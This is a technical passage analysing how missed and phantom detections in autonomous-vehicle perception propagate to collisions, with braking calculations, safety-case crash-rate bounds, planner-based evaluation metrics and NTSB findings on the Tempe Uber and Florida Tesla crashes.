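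A delay of 0.6 seconds is half of the 1.2-second threshold. At 6 m/s², about the hardest braking in the error-free runs, a car that starts braking at the threshold can avoid a collision at closing speeds up to 14.4 m/s. If it starts 0.6 seconds later, it can avoid one only at speeds up to 7.2 m/s.

The mechanism is more convincing than the percentages. No whole number of collisions in 120 runs gives 27.3%, so that figure must come from a different number of runs, which Ganiuly and colleagues do not state. They also report that time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in the error-free runs, yet emergency braking with a 1.2-second threshold activated in 6.1% of them.

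The set-up also limits the result. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name the simulator, and they injected the errors into the detector's output instead of attacking a real sensor. They do not say how long their tracker keeps an unmatched object. A tracker that keeps an unmatched object for a second, like the one Sadeghi and colleagues used, would not have lost it during a 0.4-second gap.

Ganiuly and colleagues chose simple rule-based controllers so that they could trace each failure to its cause. Production systems can be more complex. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned braking system whose developers first ran it for 10 million kilometres without letting it control the brakes. Such a system may handle a reappearing car better or worse than a simple controller. A braking system that also uses raw lidar points, as Autoware's does, might never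 lose the car. Ganiuly and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the architecture and not in their simulator. That is plausible for any controller that keeps no memory of an object, but 27.3% is still not an estimate for real roads.

### When the loop repairs itself

Jha and colleagues offer several reasons why most short gaps in detection do no damage. The driving systems they tested recalculate their outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the brakes before the next calculation replaces it. Kalman filtering and the controller's own smoothing both dampen sudden changes, and many driving scenes leave enough room for an error to pass harmlessly. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks without causing a safety hazard. However, these faults were mostly momentary corruptions in the computer hardware, which differ from a detector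 repeatedly missing the same dark car.

The vehicle's inertia also helps. In the cruise-control example above, the commanded acceleration changes by 6.2 m/s². If the detection gap lasts a tenth of a second, the car ends up only 3 centimetres closer than it should be and 0.6 m/s too fast. The distance error grows with the square of the gap's length, so a gap ten times as long produces a hundred times the error.

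The controller also needs time to recover between misses. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated cruise control with misses that lasted a quarter of a second on average. When misses took up about 11% of the time and the lead car held its speed, all four controllers they tested settled at a steady distance. In a harder test, the lead car kept changing speed and misses took up about 43% of the time, although the average miss lasted no longer than before. Three controllers failed, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds, and only the one Yan and colleagues had designed around the expected misses stayed stable. The target following distance was only 5 metres, which left little room for error.

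Replanning works best for actions the car can reverse. A car that has wrongly released its brakes can apply them again, but a car halfway across an oncoming lane has no equally good way to recover. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) shows how replanning can fail even when every later step works. Its controller planned to pass through an intersection because a pedestrian there was hidden from view. The car detected the pedestrian after about 1.5 seconds and braked fully, but still hit them.

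### Objects that are not there

A phantom object has the opposite effect. It gives the planner another constraint, and the car usually brakes when it doesn't need to. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted phantoms in highway driving and triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. None of the runs ended in a collision with a phantom, but sudden braking can lead to a crash with the car behind.

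An emergency brake tuned to miss fewer collisions tends to brake needlessly more often. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry in a driving-simulation contest, describes an early setting that reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions but also triggered needlessly in 29 of 46 runs without one. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked along the curb. These figures come from replayed recordings, so they do not show what would have happened if the car had braked.

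Phantoms can endanger the car that brakes for them. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and injected errors in about half of them. Missed detections and phantoms both significantly raised the odds of a collision. Phantoms probably did so because a car that brakes for one in the middle of an intersection stays longer in the path of crossing traffic.

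## Which missed detections can cause a collision, and how many does it take?

A missed detection can cause a collision only if the object is somewhere the car is about to go and the detector finds it too late for the car to avoid it by braking or steering. The latest safe detection time depends mainly on speed, distance and braking power.

### Stopping distance and delay

A car that has to stop first travels some distance at full speed while its system reacts, and then some more while the brakes slow it down. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a:

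stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If a stopped car is exactly that far ahead and the ego vehicle brakes at once, it stops just short of the car. If it brakes half a second late, it travels 10 metres first, which leaves 23.3 metres for braking, and it hits the car at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 23.3), or about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

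When the car has just enough distance to stop if it brakes without delay, this impact speed simplifies to √(2avt). It rises steeply at first, so the first missed frame adds more to it than the fifth. A delay of 0.1 seconds gives an impact at 4.9 m/s, and a delay of one second gives 15.5 m/s. With a delay of 1.7 seconds, the car hits the obstacle without having braked.

In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) use an injury model fitted to real pedestrian accidents to estimate the harm from a collision. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 39 km/h, the model puts the chance of serious injury slightly above 50% and the chance of death between 1 and 2%.

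A missed detection usually doesn't cause a collision, because the object is far enough away or the gap to it is not closing. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calls a traffic situation potentially dangerous only if a perception error in it will cause a collision. Failing to detect the car ahead, for example, may have no consequence if that car is moving faster than the ego vehicle.

Speed matters more than anything else, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 75 metres from 30 m/s. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares the effect of the same probability of a perception failure in different parts of a drive. In fast driving, a failure on the open road reduced safety more than one at an intersection, while in slow driving the reverse was true. The paper advises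 developers to improve perception for fast, open roads first and for slow, open roads last.

### Where the delay comes from

The delay in the formula is a sum of several smaller ones, and missed frames are only one of them:

- The sensor delivers a new frame only every tenth of a second in a system running at ten frames per second, so an object can wait that long before any frame shows it.
- Processing the frame, planning and applying the brakes take time even when nothing goes wrong. Kaul and colleagues assume 0.3 seconds for all of this, and *MTBF Model for AVs* assumes 0.5.
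- Each missed frame adds another tenth of a second if the object has no track yet.
- A tracker that waits for three further matches before it creates a track adds 0.3 seconds.
- A controller that treats a returning object as new brakes late, by 0.6 seconds on average in the highway simulations of Ganiuly and colleagues.
- Some systems hold back the brakes on purpose to filter out false alarms, as the Uber test vehicle in Tempe did for one second.

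If the detector misses a car in its first five frames, the missed frames, the confirmation and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds delay braking by 1.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, that delay adds 22 metres, two-thirds of the braking distance in the example above, and brings the total stopping distance to about 55 metres.

Missed frames cost less if the car already has a track, because the delay then begins only when the tracker drops it.

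### How many chances the detector gets

Before the car reaches the point where it must brake, it usually has some spare distance, and the detector gets several chances to find the object there. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) puts this into a formula for a car that brakes fully as soon as it measures an obstacle closer than a threshold c. If the braking distance is b, the spare distance is r = c − b. With f frames per second, the number of frames the system is certain to get in that distance is:

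k = r × f / v, rounded down

With a 50-metre threshold, the same car at 20 m/s has 16.7 metres to spare, enough for 8 frames at ten frames per second.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) distinguishes between response time and frame-processing time. The paper studies robot arms working beside people, but the distinction is also useful for cars. The time a machine needs to respond after a detection shortens the distance left for detecting an obstacle, and the time it needs to process each frame determines how many frames fit into that distance. If the car in the example needs 0.3 seconds to respond, it loses 6 metres, and only 5 frames fit into the remaining 10.7 metres.

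Zhang and colleagues then calculate the probability of a collision as the probability that the detector misses in all m of these frames:

P(collision) = (1 − recall)ᵐ

If misses are independent and recall is 0.7, the probability of missing an object in all 5 frames is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If misses cluster as in the earlier illustration, with each miss followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 5.

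### Fourteen missed frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues traced one such case all the way from the crash back to the individual frame. They wanted to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and to connect the crash rate that matters for a whole vehicle with the miss rate that engineers can measure for its detector.

A hazardous misperception pattern pairs a driving situation in which a wrong move would lead to a crash with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. For a car waiting to turn left, the detector could miss the oncoming car for several frames, or it could put that car in the wrong place for several frames and the system could misjudge its speed. Errors that match no pattern do not count against the detector. Because the patterns come from the vehicle's dynamics, engineers can work them out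 once and recalculate only the error rates when they retrain the detector.

In the worked example, a car is stopped ahead in city traffic. The ego vehicle drives at no more than 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and receives ten frames per second from a lidar detector. Its comfortable braking rate is 2.01 m/s² and its maximum is 2.86 m/s². It should start braking about 35 metres from the stopped car and stop 4 metres behind it.

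If the system loses the stopped car while braking, it may speed up again, at up to 3.02 m/s². Using a calculation and simulations, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable lasts 0.48 seconds and starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car. By that point the ego vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s and is 15.5 metres from the stopped car. Even its hardest braking needs 15.4 metres, which leaves almost no margin.

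An interruption at the start of braking would have to last much longer to cause a collision, about 1.2 seconds, because the car is already at the speed limit and cannot accelerate.

At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds is about 5 frames. Salay and colleagues add the 9 missed frames it takes for their tracker to lose the car, for a total of 14, or 1.4 seconds.

That number is specific to this car. Its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², is less than half the 6 m/s² in the earlier example. If it could brake at 6 m/s², the same interruption at the same point could last about a second before a crash became unavoidable.

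### From fourteen frames to a crash rate

Braking comfortably from 11.11 m/s takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues ask how likely the detector is to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of them. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame, and misses are independent, the answer is a binomial sum:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, n) × pⁿ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁿ, for n from 14 to 55

The value of p was measured on recordings from the KITTI dataset, separately for normal scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects within 40 metres. Each value was then raised to allow for sampling error.

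| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |
| Largest plausible share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by their shares gives about 1 in 10,000 for each stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. It covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.22% of frames complete such an encounter. They also assume that 14 misses always end in a crash. Under these assumptions, the bound is 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames.

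At 40 km/h a car processes 900 frames per kilometre, so the bound allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres from a single kind of situation. This is an upper limit, not a prediction, but it would still be too high to put a car on the road.

The calculation is deliberately cautious, which explains part of the excess. It counts any 14 misses out of 55, even scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. Salay and colleagues point out that two separate groups of nine misses would be harmless.

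Another part comes from having too little data. Almost 90% of the bound is due to the crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars there than in normal scenes. The crowded scenes have only 67 frames and 3 misses, so the allowance for sampling error more than doubles their miss rate. More recordings of crowded streets would probably lower the bound without changing the detector.

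Salvi and colleagues applied the stopped-car case to their camera detector, which has a miss rate of about 23%. They left out the step with 14 frames out of 55 and treated every missed frame as a crash. This gave a bound of 5.1 crashes in 10,000 frames, which is more than 2,000 times higher than the original bound and amounts to about one crash every 2 kilometres.

This is less cautious than it sounds, because the calculation includes only one frame per stopped car, although the approach lasts up to 55 frames. If Salvi and colleagues had kept the original step, a miss rate of 23% would have produced at least 14 misses in about 40% of approaches. If the 14 misses must be consecutive and are independent, the same miss rate produces them in about 4 in 100 million approaches. The definition of a dangerous sequence can therefore matter more than the quality of the detector.

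### What clustered misses do to the bound

The binomial sum holds only if misses are independent, which, as Salay and colleagues concede, is not true of unusual cars.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, think it is unrealistic to assume that a learned detector's misses are independent. In their example from KITTI, a lidar detector lost a tracked car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and dark. If the tracker's confidence that the car exists starts at 99.9% and the detector misses 5% of the time, treating the three misses as independent lowers that confidence to 11%, while allowing for persistent misses lowers it only to 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that allows for persistent misses by giving each object a hidden state, detectable or not, and this improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.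 Wrongly assuming independence can therefore do harm on the road as well as in a safety argument, because it makes a tracker drop a car too soon.

The same two-state model shows how sensitive the stopped-car bound is to clustered misses. If the miss rate stays at 6.7% but each miss has a 0.5 probability of being followed by another, the chance of 14 consecutive misses somewhere in 55 frames is about 1.8 in 10,000. That is 15 times the bound for normal scenes, even though the bound also counts misses that aren't consecutive. With a probability of 0.9, the chance rises to about 1 in 12. Neither value is a measurement, but the calculation shows that an upper bound that assumes independent misses no longer holds when misses cluster even moderately.

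Rare cars that the detector never finds would have a similar effect. If one stopped car in 10,000 were like this, it would add 1 in 10,000 to the crash probability per stop, doubling the bound. To be 95% confident that the share is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need to test about 30,000 different stopped cars and find no such case. The 1,479 frames in the test contain far fewer cars than that, and many frames may show the same cars.

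Salay and colleagues propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars. This would fix the argument in principle, but someone would have to decide in advance which cars are unusual and collect enough examples of them.

### Why average precision cannot rank misses

A safety case needs a detailed analysis of each situation, so researchers have looked for a score that can identify the dangerous misses directly from recorded data, which the usual detection scores cannot do.

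Average precision summarises a detector's precision P over all levels of recall R:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR

Precision and recall are ratios of counts, and neither formula includes an object's distance, speed or direction. If a scene contains ten cars and the detector misses one, recall is 0.9 whether the missed car is braking directly ahead or parked 50 metres away.

The official nuScenes score includes penalties for errors in position, size, heading and speed, but only for detections that match a real object. A missed object has no matching detection, so it affects the score only through average precision.

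In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles at a time from the true object lists of nuScenes scenes. The nuScenes score stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, fast or slow.

One remedy is to give each object a weight. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines a safety-weighted recall, in which each object counts according to its criticality κ:

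weighted recall = (sum of κ over detected objects) / (sum of κ over all real objects)

For detected objects, the numerator uses the criticality calculated from the detector's output, which may differ slightly from the true value. Suppose one of the ten cars has a criticality of 1 and the other nine have 0.1 each. Missing the critical car gives a weighted recall of 0.47, and missing one of the others gives 0.95. Ordinary recall is 0.9 in both cases.

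Everything now depends on how the weights are chosen. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the criticality of an object by the likely severity of a collision with it. For vehicles, one part of the criticality comes from time to collision (TTC):

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Every pedestrian within a radius of about 5 to 6 metres at walking speed counts as fully critical, because people on foot can change direction suddenly. In the final score, the worst miss counts sixteen times and the second worst four times, so that many good detections don't hide one very bad miss.

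Gamerdinger and colleagues leave out tracking on the grounds that it depends strongly on detection, so their score cannot distinguish a single missed frame that a tracker would bridge from the fourteenth missed frame in a row. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and the formula does not tie them to what a particular car would do.

### Scoring a miss by what it does to the plan

Philion and colleagues avoided choosing weights by using a planner instead. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will go, given the map and the objects around it. For each moment in the next few seconds, the network assigns a probability to every cell of a grid around the car. Philion and colleagues run it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and compare the two predictions:

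PKL = Σ D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) ), summed over future moments

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In a made-up example with two outcomes, the planner receives the true objects and gives a 90% probability to stopping behind a car and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the car, the probabilities swap, and the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.8. If the detector misses a car parked in another street, the probabilities stay the same and the score is zero.

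In the deletion test, this score rose when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. Philion and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of flawed detection sets that their score and the nuScenes score ranked differently by danger. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with the planner-based score. Each set contained one phantom per frame and missed only 5% of objects, so the result probably reflects phantoms as much as misses. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may not have understood the task.

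*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared the score with mean average precision for three detectors. Both ranked the detectors in the same order, but they differed in particular situations. For one detector, mean average precision was almost the same whether the car was standing still (0.49) or moving very slowly (0.51), while the planner-based error was about ten times as high for the slowly moving car (1.35 instead of 0.13). A missed detection can change little in a stationary car's plan. According to the paper, the planner also receives no route, so at a junction it may have no way to determine whether to turn left or right.

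Philion and colleagues make the calculation manageable by assuming that no road user reacts to anything new during the next few seconds. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the car would recover once the detector finds the object.

It also measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm follows. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, by Li and Yang, gives the example of a car that makes a long detour around a nonexistent traffic cone, which changes the plan a lot but does little harm. In another example, a car moves slightly to the side and hits a real cone.

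Li and Yang instead use the values on which a planner bases its choice. Their planner assigns a utility to each possible action in each possible state of the world, and selects the action with the highest expected utility, EU. Let a\* be the best action given the true objects. For any other action a, the planner's preference for a\* is EU(a\*) − EU(a). The score is the largest drop in this preference that the perception error causes:

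score = the lowest value, over all actions a, of [EU(a\*) − EU(a)] with detected objects − [EU(a\*) − EU(a)] with true objects

In one of their illustrations, hitting a cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5, so the planner prefers braking by 5 points when the detector reports a cone in the car's path. If the detector misses the cone, driving on has a utility of 0, and the planner prefers driving on by 5 points. The score is the change in the preference for braking, which falls from 5 to −5, giving −10. Missing a cone at the roadside changes neither utility, so it scores zero.

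Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 m/s with a planner that brakes at up to 4 m/s² and needs about 30 metres to stop. They removed a stationary vehicle from the object list at various distances. The score of Philion and colleagues rated missing the vehicle at the closest distance as the worst. Li and Yang's score rated missing it at 30 metres as the worst, because the car could only just have avoided it there. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have crashed even with perfect detection. A second planner, which brakes at up to 6 m/s², needs about 20 metres to stop.

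The ranking makes sense for counting avoidable collisions, but it can understate the harm of a missed detection at close range. If the car detects the vehicle at 20 metres and immediately brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the vehicle at 6 m/s, compared with 14 m/s without braking. How well the score reflects this difference depends on how much better the planner's utility rates a slow collision than a fast one.

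Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenarios on which their score disagreed with either the nuScenes score or the score of Philion and colleagues. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score in 82% of the comparisons with the nuScenes score, but in only 61% of those with Philion and colleagues' score. Li and Yang also tracked a detector through 15 rounds of training. The nuScenes score tended to improve until the end, whereas both planner-based scores hardly improved after the seventh round.

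Any such score depends on its planner, so a flawed planner would give flawed ratings, and Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners. One alternative is to use geometry alone, without a planner. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents a score based on simple constraints on the detected boxes and checks it against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. According to Kaul and colleagues, the score requires the detected box to cover the whole real object as seen from the ego vehicle. That makes it more useful for judging badly placed boxes than for ranking objects that have no box.

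### Scoring a miss by the braking it demands

Kaul and colleagues also do without a planner. Their score is the hardest braking that a missed object would have required at any moment during the miss. For an object moving at constant speed, with a distance R, a closing speed Δv and a reaction time t:

required braking = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

The full version also accounts for the object's own braking or acceleration. Kaul and colleagues set t to 0.3 seconds and cap the result at 10 m/s², roughly the physical limit.

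The table applies the formula to an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped car, and shows the effect of each additional missed frame. It assumes that the detector receives ten frames per second and should have found the car at 60 metres.

| Distance at which the detector finds the car | Frames missed | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 3.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 | 4.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 10 | 5.9 m/s² |
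| 30 m | 15 | 8.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 20 | 14.3 m/s² (not possible) |

A car that can brake at 6 m/s² avoids a collision here after ten missed frames but not after eleven. This calculation uses the stopping-distance formula, solved for deceleration instead of distance.

The score identifies misses that time to collision (TTC) would overlook. Because TTC is the distance divided by the closing speed, the formula can be written as Δv / (2 × (TTC − t)), so at the same TTC, a faster approach requires harder braking. At a TTC of four seconds, a closing speed of 10 m/s requires 1.4 m/s² and one of 30 m/s requires 4.1 m/s². Kaul and colleagues found that 32% of the 3,237 missed objects that required more than 3 m/s² had a TTC of more than four seconds.

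On nuScenes, a detector that combined lidar and camera data produced about 3,400 phantom cars, compared with more than 36,000 for each of two lidar systems. However, it missed more real cars, and its misses had the highest total braking demand of the three. Part of the difference may arise because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three detectors, even though their confidence scores are not directly comparable.

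The score keeps only the highest value, so it does not reflect how long a miss lasts. It also assumes that the car can only brake. The system missed one car directly ahead in 38 annotated frames, and the score reached its cap of 10 m/s², although steering around that car would have required a sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s². Kaul and colleagues therefore report a separate steering score. Moving sideways by a distance y in a time T requires an acceleration of 2y/T². In the table above, a car that detects the obstacle at 40 metres has about 1.7 seconds left after reacting. Moving over by 2.3 metres in that time, enough to clear another car with some margin, requires about 1.6 m/s². The steering score does not account for whether the next lane is free.

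The largest uncertainty is which missed objects to score. Kaul and colleagues first test whether the object and the ego vehicle could collide within five seconds. Their main test allows for any moderate braking, acceleration or steering by either vehicle, and 98% of the misses pass it. Only 2% pass a stricter test, which assumes that both vehicles continue as they are. They rate 2,946 misses as critical or worse with the main test and 47 with the stricter one. The main test includes many cars on the other side of the road, while the stricter one can exclude a car that is about to turn into the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues suggest replacing either test with one that uses a map of the lanes.

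## What do investigations of real crashes show about the chain?

Crash investigators work backwards from the impact, and they can rarely trace events all the way to the sensors. They came closest with a crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, because the company testing the car gave them its recorded data. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept discarding the record of her movement and did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact.

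### Tempe: an object detected, but never followed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A test operator sat behind the wheel. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it where there was no crosswalk.

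Uber's software classified every object as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions already recorded for it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the history from before the change.

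The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it consistently classified them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

The table shows what the car recorded, except for the last column, which is calculated from the recorded speeds and distances. That column gives the constant braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, if braking had begun at that moment with no reaction time.

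| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
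| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her. Four tenths of a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as new, losing the speed estimate. Each later change of class had the same effect. This is the track restart described earlier, but it happened without a missed detection. In Uber's system, an object's class also determined how much of its tracking history the software could use.

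The resets don't explain everything. The class remained "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of unbroken history of her moving sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed her recorded movement. The software did not predict a path across the car's lane before 1.2 seconds.

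At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, the planner treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the lane, and that plan no longer worked.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced it because the system's false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres.

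The system did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

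Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began, which is enough to estimate what other rules would have achieved. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². The estimates below assume that the brakes respond instantly.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
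| Brake at once within Uber's two limits | about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |
| Brake at once at up to 7 m/s², with the second limit raised to 20 m/s³ | about 10 m/s (37 km/h) |
| Brake at once at 9 m/s² | stops just short of her |

Removing the one-second suppression alone would therefore have made little difference. The system limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than it had left. This limit mattered about as much as the better-known suppression. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

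### The safeguards that were missing

The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman walked. The emergency brake activated 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. In a closed-course test by Thatcham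 Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it, which partly supports Volvo's results.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time. It lists her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

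Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions, because the new version included other changes and part of the improvement came from classifying her correctly.

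### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

Two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida come closer to a simple missed detection. In both, a truck pulling a semitrailer crossed a divided highway in front of a car using Autopilot. This Tesla driver-assistance package combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane-keeping and requires constant driver supervision. Neither car braked. Each hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, tearing off the car's roof.

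In the first crash, a car and a truck collided near Williston in May 2016. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was travelling at 74 mph (33 m/s), the speed its driver had set almost two minutes earlier. The road was straight, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car's data contain no sign that its systems identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had registered no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, so it held its speed, as a planner does when its object list is empty.

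This miss was arguably a design limitation more than a detector error. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. Tesla had built its collision warning and emergency brake to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. It also surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed emergency brakes for such crashes up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA found no defect.

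The second crash, in Delray Beach in March 2019, has a slightly fuller record. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car was travelling at 69 mph (31 m/s) and the truck was crossing at about 11 mph. Tesla told the investigators that its vision system "did not consistently detect and track" the truck as it crossed, so the system may have detected the truck in some frames. Emergency braking required the vision system and the radar to agree on an object, and they never did.

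Requiring the camera and radar to agree suppresses phantom detections but misses more real objects. If a camera detects an object with a probability of 0.9, a radar detects it with a probability of 0.8 and their errors are independent, both detect it 72% of the time and at least one detects it 98% of the time. The chance that both detect it could be far lower than 72% for the side of a truck that is hard for both sensors to detect.

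The Tesla also had little time to stop. A security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash. The truck began to cross after that, when the Tesla was at most about 123 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s² from 31 m/s takes 79 metres, which leaves at most 44 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for detection, tracking and reaction. The 14 missed frames in Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example last just as long. At highway speed, detecting a crossing truck only in scattered frames may be no better than never detecting it.

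As in Tempe, the official causes do not include the missed detection. NTSB attributes the Delray Beach crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which came from overreliance on automation. Autopilot had detected no hands on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would not have shown its first warning until about 25 seconds. NTSB also lists as contributing factors that Autopilot's design let the driver disengage from driving and that Tesla did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was meant for. The findings on the Williston crash are similar.

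### Probes and recalls in 2025 and 2026

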